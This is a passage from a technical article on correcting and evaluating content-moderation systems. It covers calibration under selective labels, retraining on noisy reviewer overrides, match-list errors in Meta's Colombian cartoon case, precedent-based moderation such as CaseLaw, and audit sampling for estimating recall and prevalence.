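| 0.9 | 9 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.19 | 16% |
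| 0.99 | 99 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 10.1 | 91% |

If a platform set its automatic removal threshold at a raw score of 0.95, it would be wrong to remove five out of six posts that scored exactly 0.95. The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so the problem doesn't show up in AUROC.

The formula fails if the classifier's scores decided which posts entered the training set. In the log of flagged posts, 90% break the rule, so the training prior odds are 9 and the formula would divide the model's odds by 891. But a model trained on that log correctly learns that a typical flagged post has a 90% chance of breaking the rule, and the formula would reduce this to 1%. The harmless posts in the log are not a random sample, because the classifier flagged the ones that most resemble violations. The right method here is to weight each post by the inverse of its review probability. With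 a weight of 496 for each audited post, violations make up about 1% of the weighted data, and no further correction for prevalence is needed.

Giving overrides extra weight also distorts scores. Suppose the team counts each cleared flag nine times to make the model learn more from its mistakes. The 800 cleared flags then count as much as the 7,200 confirmed ones, and the model gives a typical flagged post a 50% chance of breaking the rule. The team can correct this by multiplying the predicted odds by nine, which restores the chance to 90%.

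If the team also counts each audited miss nine times, it multiplies the odds of a violation by nine among unflagged posts. Extra weight on every override therefore lowers scores for posts the old classifier flagged and raises them for posts it didn't, so no single factor can correct both errors.

Real training sets often combine several of these distortions, so teams usually finish by fitting a correction to data. One common method, Platt scaling, replaces the raw log-odds z with a·z + b and chooses a and b to match the labels on held-out posts. The correction for a half-positive training set is the special case where a = 1 and b = −ln 99, or about −4.6. The held-out posts also need weights that account for each post's chance of being reviewed.

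### When a new threshold is enough

A platform that only wants fewer false flags can raise the threshold if the classifier still ranks posts well. With the scores from the previous section, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would remove 450 of the 800 false flags. Precision would rise from 90% to 95%, and recall would fall from 72% to 66.5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would instead raise recall to 81% and cut precision to 74%. Staff can reverse either change immediately, whereas retraining could change the decision on any of the million posts.

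Recalibration can also handle a change in prevalence. Suppose violations double from 1% to 2% of posts during an election but look the same as before. The prior odds roughly double, so a post that scored 0.5 now has a 67% chance of breaking the rule. To correct the scores, the team only needs a new estimate of prevalence.

Sorting the overrides by score and type of post helps to show whether to recalibrate the classifier or retrain it. If reviewers clear 40% of the posts of every type that score 0.8, the scores are too high and recalibration will fix them. If they clear 80% of the jokes at that score but 5% of everything else, no threshold can separate the jokes from the attacks, and the team should retrain.

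*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates (2026)* examines probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. After an update to the language model, an unchanged probe's threshold can be wrong, so the probe flags far too many prompts or too few. The paper proposes running 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold to give the intended false positive rate.

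Measuring the false positive rate on stored benign prompts after an update requires no new labels or training, but the team must have kept the prompts themselves, because their old scores are useless after the update. This measurement revealed far more of the damage than a rule based on AUROC did. It can't show how many harmful prompts the probe now misses, since all the stored prompts are benign.

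### Training on labels that contain mistakes

If the team retrains on overrides, some of the labels will be wrong. Sculley and Cormack studied this problem in spam filters, which learn from users' reports, in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (2008). They found that noisy feedback could harm or even break the best filters of the time. They could make the filters robust to random mistakes, but real users' mistakes remained difficult to handle.

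In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) asked whether real labelling mistakes do more harm than random ones. They used 80,476 emails labelled by volunteers, who disagreed with a more careful set of reference labels on about 7%. They trained filters on the volunteers' labels and measured the error rate against the reference labels, setting each filter's threshold so that it misclassified equal shares of spam and legitimate mail.

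| Filter | Usual settings | Noise-tolerant settings |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| Logistic regression | 4.3% | 2.1% |

The noise-tolerant settings reduce the influence of individual examples. For logistic regression, Cormack and Kołcz cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, from 0.01 to 0.001. The improved filters made fewer mistakes than the people who had trained them, although logistic regression trained on accurate labels had an error rate below 0.5%.

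The choice of test labels mattered almost as much. The better support vector machine appeared to have an error rate of 6.8% instead of 1.8% when it was tested against a second set of volunteers' labels. Cormack and Kołcz think errors in the test labels explain much of the earlier pessimism about real users' mistakes. A platform that tests its classifier on ordinary reviewers' labels could similarly be measuring mostly the reviewers' errors.

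These results apply to training sets with about 7% wrong labels. Single-reviewer overrides can be wrong much more often, as in the earlier example with 98% precision, where 72% of them were mistakes. A low learning rate can't fix a model if most of its training labels for some kind of post are wrong.

A classifier can learn the mistakes in its training labels when they follow a pattern. In *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, Cormack and Mojdeh trained new filters on the decisions of a commercial spam filter, with no human labels. The commercial filter recognised near-copies of reported spam and missed 6.6% of spam. At the same false positive rate, a logistic regression filter trained on its decisions missed 6.0%, because it had learned to reproduce most of the commercial filter's errors. A naive Bayes filter, which models spam and legitimate mail separately,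 missed only 0.3%.

The original filter's mistakes depended on what other people had reported, which is hard to infer from an email's text, so naive Bayes could treat them as noise. Cormack and Mojdeh repeated the test with SpamAssassin, which also uses patterns in the text. None of the new filters, used alone, beat SpamAssassin. The best one missed 18.9% of spam, compared with 16.7% for SpamAssassin.

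A moderation classifier trained on flags that reviewers confirmed without checking is probably closer to the SpamAssassin case. The new model takes the same text as input as the old one, so it can easily learn the errors that reviewers let through.

Software can search for wrong labels and delete or reverse them, but this doesn't always help. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction (2026)* tested three detection methods on data for about 870,000 apps. At their default settings, the methods together marked 392,954 apps as suspect, but all three agreed on only 7,598. Deleting suspect apps lowered AUROC at every setting, and deleting more of them lowered it further. Reversing the labels of the apps on which all three methods agreed made no real difference to AUROC, which went from 0.7941 to 0.7935.

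If the test labels contained similar errors, they could have hidden some benefit. Even so, the result supports OpenAI's practice of sending suspect labels back to people. People can also fabricate feedback, so a team should check its source before training on it. For example, *Trusting spam reporters (2008)* proposes trusting reporters according to their record.

### Keeping what the model already knows

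A neural network that trains only on new data can lose earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy, called replay, is to store some old examples and mix them into each update. According to the research reviewed in *CLaaS (2026)*, forgetting also affects large language models and gets worse as they grow.

Senarath and Purohit (2025), in *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems*, measured forgetting on three collections of online comments, most of them built for research on hate speech. They divided each collection by the group the comments were about, such as women or Muslims, and trained a language model on the comments about each group in turn. The table gives average accuracy across all the groups after the last update.

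| Comments from | New data only | With 500 stored examples | With stored examples and reworded copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sites | 13% | 64% | 76% |
| Twitter and Gab | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| YouTube, Twitter and Reddit | 12% | 26% | 43% |

On the news comments, accuracy on a group fell by an average of 77 percentage points from its peak when the model trained only on new data, and by 17 points when it also replayed stored examples. Choosing those examples by more elaborate methods than random sampling made little difference. The reworded copies, made by replacing words with related ones from Wiktionary, helped much more.

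A yes/no moderation classifier should forget less than this. Senarath and Purohit treated hate against each group as a separate category, so recognising hate but naming the wrong group counted as an error. Part of the loss they measured comes from confusing categories that a yes/no classifier doesn't have to distinguish.

Pinterest tested replay on a task closer to ordinary moderation, using six months of production data. Gao and colleagues updated the model monthly, starting each time from the previous month's version. Each update used a fixed-size batch that combined a representative sample of stored items, items near the decision boundary and recent items. If a batch's share of positives was too far from the natural rate, or its scores were distributed too differently from those of a reference sample, the system rejected it, added more representative items and tried again. These checks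 let the team emphasise difficult items without causing the distorted scores described above.

Gao and colleagues tested each model on the following month's data, automatically passing the lower-scoring half of items. The models missed 13.3% of low-quality items on average, compared with 17.7% when the team replayed only a representative random sample. The test was offline, so the live improvements Pinterest reports for its classifier don't come from these updates.

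### Labels that go out of date

Old examples are useful only if their labels match the current rule. After a policy change, the team can often recheck only some of the labels. If the new rule bans everything the old one did and more, the team needs to recheck only the "harmless" labels. If the new rule only removes restrictions, it needs to recheck only the "violation" labels.

Suppose the platform decides to allow people to use slurs about their own group. The 800 posts that reviewers cleared are still allowed. If 600 of the 7,200 confirmed violations contain such slurs, reviewers need to recheck only those. If they don't have time before the next update, the team should leave out the 600 posts and keep the thousands of other labels, which the change didn't affect.

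Labels can also change after training. A user may win an appeal weeks after the platform removed a post, so the newest data contain wrongful removals that are still labeled as violations. Before each full retraining, the team should look up the latest decision on every stored post. It could also wait for the appeal period to end before giving recent removals full weight.

### Separating fast labels from slow ones

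Waiting makes labels more reliable but less current. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) examines this tradeoff in a system with a similar feedback loop. A classifier ranks each day's card payments, and investigators check the 100 most suspicious cards by calling the holders. These calls provide labels quickly, but only for a few payments. The other labels arrive later, when cardholders dispute payments or the bank counts undisputed payments as genuine.

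The researchers trained one model on the investigators' feedback and another on the delayed labels, then averaged their scores. They compared this with a single model trained on both kinds of label, and retrained every model daily. The table gives results for 54.8 million payments from 2014 and 2015, of which 0.24% were fraudulent, with a simulated delay of seven days.

| Training labels | Fraudulent share of the 100 cards checked | AUROC on all payments |
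|---|---|---|
| Feedback and delayed labels, separate models | 37% | 0.94 |
| Feedback only | 32% | 0.87 |
| Feedback and delayed labels, one model | 25% | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 25% | 0.94 |
| Every recent label without delay (not possible in practice) | 30% | 0.96 |

In the single model, the delayed labels far outweighed the feedback because the dataset averages about 185,000 payments a day. Training a separate model on the feedback gave it the same weight as the delayed labels. The feedback-only model was good at choosing among the riskiest cards but the worst at ranking all payments.

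Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried to correct the feedback-only model by weighting payments, but the fraudulent share of checked cards fell from 32% to 26%. They explain that riskier payments are more likely to be reviewed, so the weights reduced the influence of the riskiest ones, which matter most for choosing cards to check. Weighting can therefore make a model worse at ordering the top of the review queue. The same method worked when selection depended only on the payment amount.

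A platform could copy the design by training one model on reviewed flags and another on random audits and older, settled labels, then averaging their scores. The average may not be a calibrated probability, so the team would have to recalibrate it.

The platform's delayed labels would be weaker than the bank's, though. Cardholders have a financial reason to dispute fraud, but users in the running example reported only 140 of the 2,800 missed violations, so random audits are the better source of labels for the second model.

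### Small updates or full retraining

A small update starts from the current weights and trains on the newest labels, ideally mixed with some older ones. A full retraining starts from a fixed earlier model and uses all the data the team has kept. Small updates are faster and need less compute, but a label that later proves wrong still affects the weights after the team deletes it from the log. A team that discovers a bad batch of overrides therefore has to go back to a model from before that batch.

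*Regime-Conditional Verification (2026)* reports tests of small updates to a safety probe, using prompts that the safety model Llama Guard 3 had classified. Each of 100 episodes allowed up to four repair attempts with 300 labels each, and the system used a separate set of 300 labels to decide whether to accept the update. It accepted 79 updates. Recall rose in 44 of them, stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight. Wrongful blocking rose in 25, by less than one percentage point each time, and fell in 12.

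The median gain in recall was 1.4 percentage points, which is at most four prompts in a set of 300. The researchers measured it on the same prompts they used to decide whether to accept the update, so the true gain may be smaller. The 21 episodes without a successful repair started from a lower median recall, 71% compared with 79% for the others. This suggests that small updates work better when the damage is minor.

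Retraining often helps little if the added labels are old or uninformative. The card-fraud study also tested a 15-day delay in labels. On the 2014–2015 data, a model retrained daily on delayed labels found fraud on 24% of checked cards, compared with 23% for a model that was never updated. Adding a separate model trained on recent feedback raised the share to 38%.

The platform in the running example collects about 27 overrides a day, too few for a useful daily update on most types of post. It could retrain fully every month or two, and also after a policy change or after finding many bad labels. For a new and urgent kind of attack, it could make a small update on examples of the attack, with replay, then include those examples in the next full retraining. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself (2026)* describes a system that retrains automatically when enough new data has arrived, the model has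 reached a certain age or the data has drifted. The retrained model can be rejected if it does poorly on a fixed test set that is never used for training.

A team with only a few noisy corrections may be better off not updating the weights. *LiSA (2026)* keeps the guardrail's weights fixed and turns users' corrections into policies stored in memory, which the guardrail uses when judging new inputs.

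## Correcting match lists, precedents and written rules

Platforms make many moderation decisions without a trained classifier. They may remove an image because it matches an entry on a list, or have a language model judge a post against a written rule and similar past cases. An override can correct the list, the rule or the stored cases without retraining.

| What the team changes | When the change takes effect | What it affects | How to undo it |
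|---|---|---|---|
| An entry on a match list | When the list updates | Copies of one item | Delete or restore the entry |
| A precedent | When it enters the library | Posts similar enough to the stored case | Delete or relabel the case |
| A written rule | When the model receives the new text | Any post judged under that rule | Restore the old text |
| A classifier's weights | After retraining and testing | Possibly any post | Return to an earlier model |

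Undoing a change only affects later decisions. Staff still have to find and restore the posts that the system wrongly removed in the meantime.

### One wrong entry on a match list

A match list stores known items so that the system can act on copies of them automatically. Meta calls its lists "banks". Its software converts each banked image into a string of data called a hash, then looks for matches among new uploads or, for some banks, posts already on the platform. Depending on the bank, a match leads to removal, a warning screen or no action.

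The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) shows the harm one wrong entry can do. The Board hears users' appeals against Meta's decisions, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. A reviewer mistakenly put the cartoon in a bank for criminal organisations. In January 2022, the software matched the post to that entry and removed it. Meta upheld the removal on appeal, but under a different rule, on incitement to violence. It later accepted that both decisions were wrong.

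The same entry also led Meta to remove other users' copies of the cartoon. Users appealed against 215 of these removals and won 210 times. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank. The removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had reviewed the entry. Meta corrected it only after the Board took the case, and then restored the remaining posts and cancelled the penalties on users' accounts. Meta barred the Board from disclosing the total number of removals, arguing that it didn't accurately reflect the quality of the matching system.

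Two reviewers have to agree before an image goes into this type of bank. Only five of the 215 appeal decisions (2.3%) went against the cartoon. If two reviewers each made this mistake independently at that rate, they would still let in about one of every 1,850 harmless images that staff proposed for the bank, and more if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

The 210 overrides were correct, but Meta applied each one to a post rather than to the list entry that had caused the removal. A log should record which entry triggered each decision so that staff can count overrides per entry.

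### Circuit breakers and unpublished error rates

The Oversight Board asked Meta to review banked items again when many appeals against them succeed, to set a time limit for removing wrong entries, and to publish error rates for each policy. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta replied that more teams would adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses a banked item after a small number of successful appeals if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is high enough. Staff then review the item, and if it is harmless they can move it to an "ignore" bank, which prevents further removals. Meta also said that, for some established banks, teams already removed items with high appeal rates within 48 hours.

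Meta gave no figures for the breaker's trigger, but a few appeals could be enough. For example, the breaker might pause an entry when three of its first five appeals succeed. Since 98% of appeals over the cartoon succeeded, this rule would almost certainly have paused its entry by the fifth appeal. If reviewers wrongly grant 5% of appeals against correct entries, the rule would pause about one in 860 correct entries that receive five appeals.

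The breaker works only if users appeal and reviewers judge each post independently. Meta told the Board that banks can also provide guidance to people reviewing banked content. If reviewers can see that an image is in a bank for criminal organisations, they may anchor on that and reject valid appeals, and the breaker may never trip. Hiding the bank information from reviewers in at least some appeals would reduce this risk.

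Ignore banks can cause the opposite error. If staff put a harmful image in one, the software leaves every copy up, and there is no removal to appeal. Only user reports or audits would reveal the mistake. An image may also be harmless with one caption and threatening with another, but its hash is the same in both posts.

Meta declined to publish the error rates. It argued that figures for individual banks could be confusing without context, because a later enforcement step may fix an earlier error. The cartoon case partly supports this argument, since appeals reversed 210 removals. But the posts of users who hadn't appealed stayed down until the Board intervened.

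Meta said in its *Q3 2023 Quarterly Update on the Oversight Board* (2023) that it had completed its work on reviewing entries with many successful appeals. It described a working group on how to run the banks, but didn't give the appeal rates that trigger a review. It also postponed its next update on a time limit until the third quarter of 2024. In its report on the second half of 2024, Meta said it was preparing data on enforcement accuracy to share confidentially with the Board. Without public figures, outsiders can't tell how common entries like the cartoon are.

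### Changing the written rule

Correcting a match list only helps with copies of a known item. To correct a whole type of mistake, a team can edit the policy that a language model applies. For example, if reviewers keep clearing posts in which journalists quote a slur, the team can add an exception for quotations in news reports. The model can then apply the exception to similar posts, even if the slur and the story are new.

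This works only if the model follows the policy's text and not its general idea of hate speech. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore trained CoPE, their small language model, on contradictory examples. They wrote five versions of each policy, from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects they added versions that differed only in details, such as whether a particular group was protected. The same post appears in the training data with different labels under different policies, so the model has to use the policy to predict the label.

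CoPE was tested on posts and policy versions that it hadn't seen in training. Its F1 on sexual content was 89%, compared with 82% for GPT-4o, a much larger and now outdated OpenAI model. Both models scored 88% on self-harm and 84% on a public hate-speech dataset with a differently worded policy. CoPE has 9 billion parameters and returns a result in under 0.2 seconds on a single data-centre chip, so a platform could afford to run it on far more posts than it could with a large model.

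These results are good evidence that a small model can apply varied policies in English, but weaker evidence about corrections. Chakrabarti and colleagues didn't test whether editing a rule after an override fixes that type of error without causing others, and they leave feedback from moderators and appeals to future work. Most of the labels also came from an automated labeller based on GPT-4, and people mainly reviewed the posts on which its answers differed between wordings.

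A team can test an edit by running the old and new wordings on the same stored posts and reading those whose labels change. Suppose the exception for journalists in the running example changes 300 of the 8,000 reviewed posts from "violation" to "harmless". If reviewers had cleared 120 of these and confirmed the other 180 as attacks, the exception is too broad. For a stricter rule, the team would also need a sample of unflagged posts, because the new wording could flag many of them.

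### Deciding by precedent

Some distinctions are easier to show with examples than to put in a rule. A precedent library stores decided cases, and the system looks up the most similar ones when it classifies a new post, as TikTok's labelling system does. The team can turn an override into a precedent by adding the post and the reviewer's decision to the library.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, describe CaseLaw, a system developed at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote. It judges a post in five steps:

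1. A model called NoteCap turns the post's text, images and audio into a structured description. It keeps about six to eight suspicious passages word for word, and adds the topic, the type of expression and a summary of the main claim.
2. A second model converts the description into a list of numbers, so that the system can measure how similar two posts are.
3. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in its library.
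4. Each case has its own similarity threshold. Every case that meets its threshold gives one vote to its label, and the label with the most votes wins. Closer cases don't get extra votes, but average similarity breaks ties.
5. If no case meets its threshold, the post goes to a human reviewer.

Both models stay fixed, so the team makes corrections in the library. Twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases in five rounds. In each round, a random 10% of the labels went through a double-blind check, and the team accepted a batch only if agreement exceeded 95%. Later cases come from the system's logs. Moderators audit a sample of these cases, and a batch can enter the library if they agree with at least 95% of the sampled labels. When the policy changes, staff find the affected cases by keyword and by similarity to example posts, and relabel them.

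Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw on posts about conflict between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then added exemptions to the policy, such as one for factual discussion of a single individual. This changed the correct label for 10,000 of the 50,000 posts in the dataset. The table gives precision and recall averaged over the four levels.

| Method | Original policy | Changed policy |
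|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Class-RAG, a fine-tuned classifier that also sees past cases | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
| Language model with examples labelled under the original policy | 64.9% / 64.9% | 54.1% / 53.8% |

The comparison after the change favours CaseLaw, because its library had the revised labels and Lu and colleagues don't report retraining the fine-tuned model on them. The results show that updating a library works better than leaving a classifier unchanged, but not that it works better than retraining. Updating the library also meant replacing the labels on about 8,000 of its 40,000 cases, if the changed labels were spread evenly. The dataset already contained the new labels, but staff on a live platform would have to find the affected cases and would probably miss some.

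An override log would make a poor library without further preparation. With 40,000 cases balanced across the labels, CaseLaw's average F1 was 83.8%. It fell to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, because common labels can win votes simply by having more cases. It fell to 69.5% when three quarters of the cases had near-duplicates in the library. The log in the running example has nine confirmed flags for every cleared one, and one popular meme could supply hundreds of its overrides. Using only 1,000 cases, even with the same mix of labels as the full library, reduced F1 to 64.0%.

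The model that writes the descriptions also affects whether repeated runs retrieve the same precedents. Lu and colleagues processed each post five times. With NoteCap, the five closest precedents never changed between runs, but with the general-purpose model GPT-6.1-sol, they changed for 12% of safe posts and 8% of unsafe ones.

### What precedents add to written rules

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested whether precedents help a model that already has the written rules. Their two models, Jev and Laya, read text as language models do but return a choice or a probability instead of a written answer. For each post, the models had to pick the rule it broke or choose "none", once with only the full list of rules and once with the five most similar past decisions added. The table shows how often they were exactly right.

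| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, with precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, with precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Full Reddit test set | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Precedents clearly helped Jev but gave Laya mixed results. Jev still scores low on the full Reddit test set. Half of the comments in that set broke no rule, so always answering "no rule broken" would score 50%.

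Much of Jev's gain may have come from copying the labels of similar cases. In another test on the Facebook data, Mazzoni and Failla withheld the written rules and replaced the policy names in the precedents with arbitrary codes. Jev was still right 52.5% of the time. A model that copies labels will probably copy wrong ones too, and Mazzoni and Failla warn that precedents can reproduce past inconsistency and bias.

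Precedents can also make a model flag too much. On a set of tweets, they lowered Laya's accuracy at detecting offensive content from 74.5% to 52.9%, mainly because it labelled many more tweets as offensive. Its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.70, so it also ranked the tweets less accurately.

### Drift without retraining

CaseLaw's weights can't drift, because nobody updates them, but its decisions can drift as the library changes.

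**Wrong precedents.** A wrong label in a precedent library can decide similar posts as soon as staff add it, whereas one wrong label among thousands usually has little effect on a classifier's weights. Enough other close precedents can outvote it. If 5% of labels are wrong, independently of each other, a decision based on one precedent is wrong 5% of the time, and a majority vote of three is wrong only 0.7% of the time. But a new type of post has few close precedents, and they may all come from one reviewer who misunderstood the rule.

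CaseLaw's library could also accumulate errors as it grows. The labels in its logs appear to be the system's own decisions, and moderators check only a sample of them. Most cases in an accepted batch would then have labels that no person had checked, and those labels would count as votes when CaseLaw classifies later posts. Taori and Hashimoto studied the same kind of loop, but in their work the errors build up in the model's weights rather than in a library.

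The 95% bar doesn't prevent this when violations are rare, because moderators will agree with almost every label even if the system misses every violation. Auditing the "safe" cases separately wouldn't help, since nearly all of them really are safe. It would be more reliable to admit only cases that a person has judged without seeing the system's label.

Wrong precedents are easier to trace than wrong training labels. If the system logs which precedents counted toward each decision, staff can delete a bad one and recheck the posts it helped to decide. They need to include any of those posts that have since become precedents.

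**Conflicting precedents.** If reviewers disagree about a certain kind of joke and the library stores one reviewer's decision on each example, the system may remove one such joke and allow the next, depending on which precedents are closest. Staff can look for conflicts by comparing each new case with its nearest neighbours before adding it to the library. If careful reviewers still disagree, the policy team has to clarify the rule, and staff should then relabel all the affected cases together. Otherwise, a model that reads both the rule and the precedents will receive contradictory instructions.

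A library of precedents has the same selective-label problem as a training set, because it leaves out cases that nobody reviewed. Mazzoni and Failla measured one effect of this on the full Reddit test set by limiting Jev's answers to "no rule broken" and the rules that appeared in the retrieved precedents. The share of violations that Jev matched to the correct rule fell from 43.9% to 28.7%, but its overall score rose from 53.6% to 58.2% because it answered "no rule broken" more often. The retrieved precedents included the correct rule for 52% of civility violations, but for only 12% of repost violations and 8% of violations of location rules.

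If the platform in the running example built a library from its monthly log, every case would be a post its classifier had flagged. A system like CaseLaw would send unfamiliar posts to people, which would help catch new insults. But the library would contain no ordinary posts, so the system would also send people many of the 992,000 unflagged posts, far more than they could review. The team could store unflagged posts as "safe" without review, but every violation the classifier had missed would then become a precedent for allowing similar posts. Using randomly audited posts instead would avoid most of these errors, but at 2,000 a month the platform would need 20 months to collect as many cases as CaseLaw's library holds.

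## Testing whether a retrained classifier is better

After retraining a classifier, a team usually looks first at the override rate on flagged posts. In the running example, reviewers clear 800 of 8,000 flags, a rate of 10%. The table shows three ways this rate could fall to 5% after an update.

| | Flags | Overrides | Override rate | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 8,000 | 800 | 10% | 72% |
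| The new model is better | 8,000 | 400 | 5% | 76% |
| Reviewers start accepting half of the wrong flags | 8,000 | 400 | 5% | 72% |
| The new model flags only posts that the old one scored at 0.8 or more | 7,000 | 350 | 5% | 66.5% |

Reviewers anchored on the classifier's decisions would fail to overturn 400 false flags, even with no change in the classifier, and a classifier that flagged less content would miss another 550 violations. The override rate would look the same in all three cases.

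The reversal rate on appeals depends on who appeals. Suppose the platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and authors appeal 20% of the wrong removals and 2% of the correct ones. That makes 20 + 18 = 38 appeals. If reviewers decide them all correctly, 20 succeed, so the reversal rate is 53% although only 10% of removals were wrong. If the platform then makes appealing easier, and authors appeal 10% of the correct removals but still 20% of the wrong ones, 20 of 110 appeals succeed. The reversal rate drops to 18% even though the classifier makes the same mistakes.

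Counting removals doesn't help much either. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) notes that removals can rise because users post more hate speech, the platform enforces its rules more strictly or the rules have changed.

### Auditing the posts that the classifier passed

To measure recall, the platform has to look for misses among the unflagged posts. Suppose it draws 1% of them (9,920 posts) at random, and reviewers judge them blind. On average, they find 28 violations. Each audited post represents 100 unflagged posts, so this implies about 2,800 misses.

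The estimate is rough because it depends on a small count. If an audit finds 28 violations, the 95% confidence interval for the expected count runs from about 18.6 to 40.5. That puts the number of misses between 1,860 and 4,050. Recall is 7,200 / (7,200 + misses), so it falls between 64% and 79%. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many reviews, which is five times the platform's ordinary monthly workload.

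Reviewer error can do more damage than chance. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to violating content. If θ is the true share of violations, r the share of violations that the labeller recognises and f the share of harmless items that the labeller wrongly marks, then

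measured share = rθ + f(1 − θ).

As in the smaller audit, f matters much more than r. Even at f = 0.1%, the platform would count 38 violations instead of 28, and would estimate 3,800 misses and a recall of 65%. Overlooking a tenth of the real violations would remove only about three from the count.

Solving the equation for θ gives (measured share − f) / (r − f). Dobi and colleagues suggest this correction once f exceeds about a tenth of the measured share, and in the example f is about a quarter of it. In an audit this small, it's simpler to have experts recheck all 38 posts.

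### Sampling by score band

A purely random audit spends most of its reviews on posts that are obviously harmless. Wei and colleagues recommend splitting the posts into bands by a model's score and drawing a random sample from each. The team multiplies each band's share of violations by the number of posts in it, then adds up the results. For a fixed number of reviews, the error is smallest when the number drawn from band h is proportional to

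N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)),

where N_h is the number of posts in the band and p_h the share that break the rule. Nobody knows p_h in advance, so the team estimates it from a small pilot sample.

In the running example, the formula assigns about 300 of the 9,920 reviews to the 3,000 unflagged posts that score between 0.2 and 0.5, compared with about 30 in a random draw. This reduces the standard error of the estimated number of misses from about 530 to 450, the same reduction as adding 39% more random reviews. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 1,900 confident misses, which the scores don't help to locate.

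Wei and colleagues' method, with its best settings, saved up to half of the labelling in a simulation with comments from news sites, and it saved between 15% and 42% in six Reddit communities. A bad scoring model makes the method less efficient but can't bias the result, because people judge every sampled post. Wei and colleagues estimated that Reddit moderators had removed at most about 10% of personal attacks in a politics community and at most 84% in a legal advice community. These are upper limits because the researchers had to assume that every removal was correct.

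Pinterest samples items every day, favoring those with more views and higher risk scores, and then weights each sampled item to correct for its chance of being selected. A small constant added to the risk score means that even items with the lowest scores can be selected. In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

Favouring risky items too strongly when sampling widens the confidence interval. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, multiplying views by the score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score unchanged, because a few low-scoring items then had very large weights.

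A retrained classifier changes the scores that guide the sampling, so a fair test needs an estimate that doesn't depend on them. When simulated scores were made much less informative, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but its interval widened by 63%. Pinterest checks this by computing the estimate with both the old and the new scores when it updates the scoring model. The two results should differ only by chance.

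### When violations are very rare

*Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook measured violations of policies that only one post in 10,000 or even 100,000 breaks. The company collected about 1,000 labels a day for each policy, and on many days none of them marked a violation.

Bootstrapping, a common way to estimate uncertainty, repeatedly resamples the labels and measures how much the result varies. If the sample contains no violations, neither does any resample, so the method gives an upper limit of zero. The "rule of three", which *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) recommends to lawyers, gives a better limit. If a share p of posts break the rule, the chance of finding none in n random posts is about e^(−np), which is 5% when np = 3. Finding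 no violations in 1,000 posts therefore gives an upper limit of 3/1,000, or 0.3%. On a platform with a million posts, that limit allows up to 3,000 violations.

Torabi and colleagues combine labels from up to 30 days and divide them into five to ten score bands. In one version of their method, they add equal fractions of an imaginary violation and an imaginary harmless post to each band, using 0.2 of each when there are five bands. A band with 200 labels and no violations then has an estimated rate of 0.2/200.4, or about 0.1%, instead of zero. They weight each band's estimate by the band's size to get an overall estimate, and report an upper bound that the true prevalence should exceed only 2.5% of the time.

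The test used real scores and simulated labels. For a policy that 3 in 10,000 posts violated, the bound came close to its intended reliability with more than 20,000 labels, while bootstrapping typically set it too low. For a policy that 26 in 10,000 posts violated, the paper's methods needed 50,000 labels and bootstrapping needed at least 100,000. The simulated labels followed curves that experts had fitted by hand to past data, so the test provides little evidence about new kinds of violation.

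An upper bound is useful to a regulator who wants a cautious figure, but it's a poor way to compare two models. If reviewers find no violations, increasing the sample from 1,000 posts to 10,000 lowers the bound from 0.3% to 0.03%, even if the classifier hasn't changed. The 30-day window also makes sudden failures hard to see. If violations double for the last three days, the monthly average rises by only 10%.

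### Why the test set can favour the wrong model

Teams often test a new model on posts held back from the review log. Reviewers saw all of those posts because the old model flagged them, so the test set, like the training data, lacks the posts that the old model didn't flag. Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes can overstate true accuracy. Such figures can also rank two models in the wrong order.

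Suppose a new model drops 400 of the old model's false flags and 100 of its correct ones, but catches 600 violations that the old model missed. Its true recall is 77%, up from 72%. But on posts from the review queue, the old model's recall is 100%, because the queue contains only posts it flagged. The new model's recall there is 98.6%, and the 600 extra violations aren't in the test. A model that dropped the same flags and caught nothing new would get the same result.

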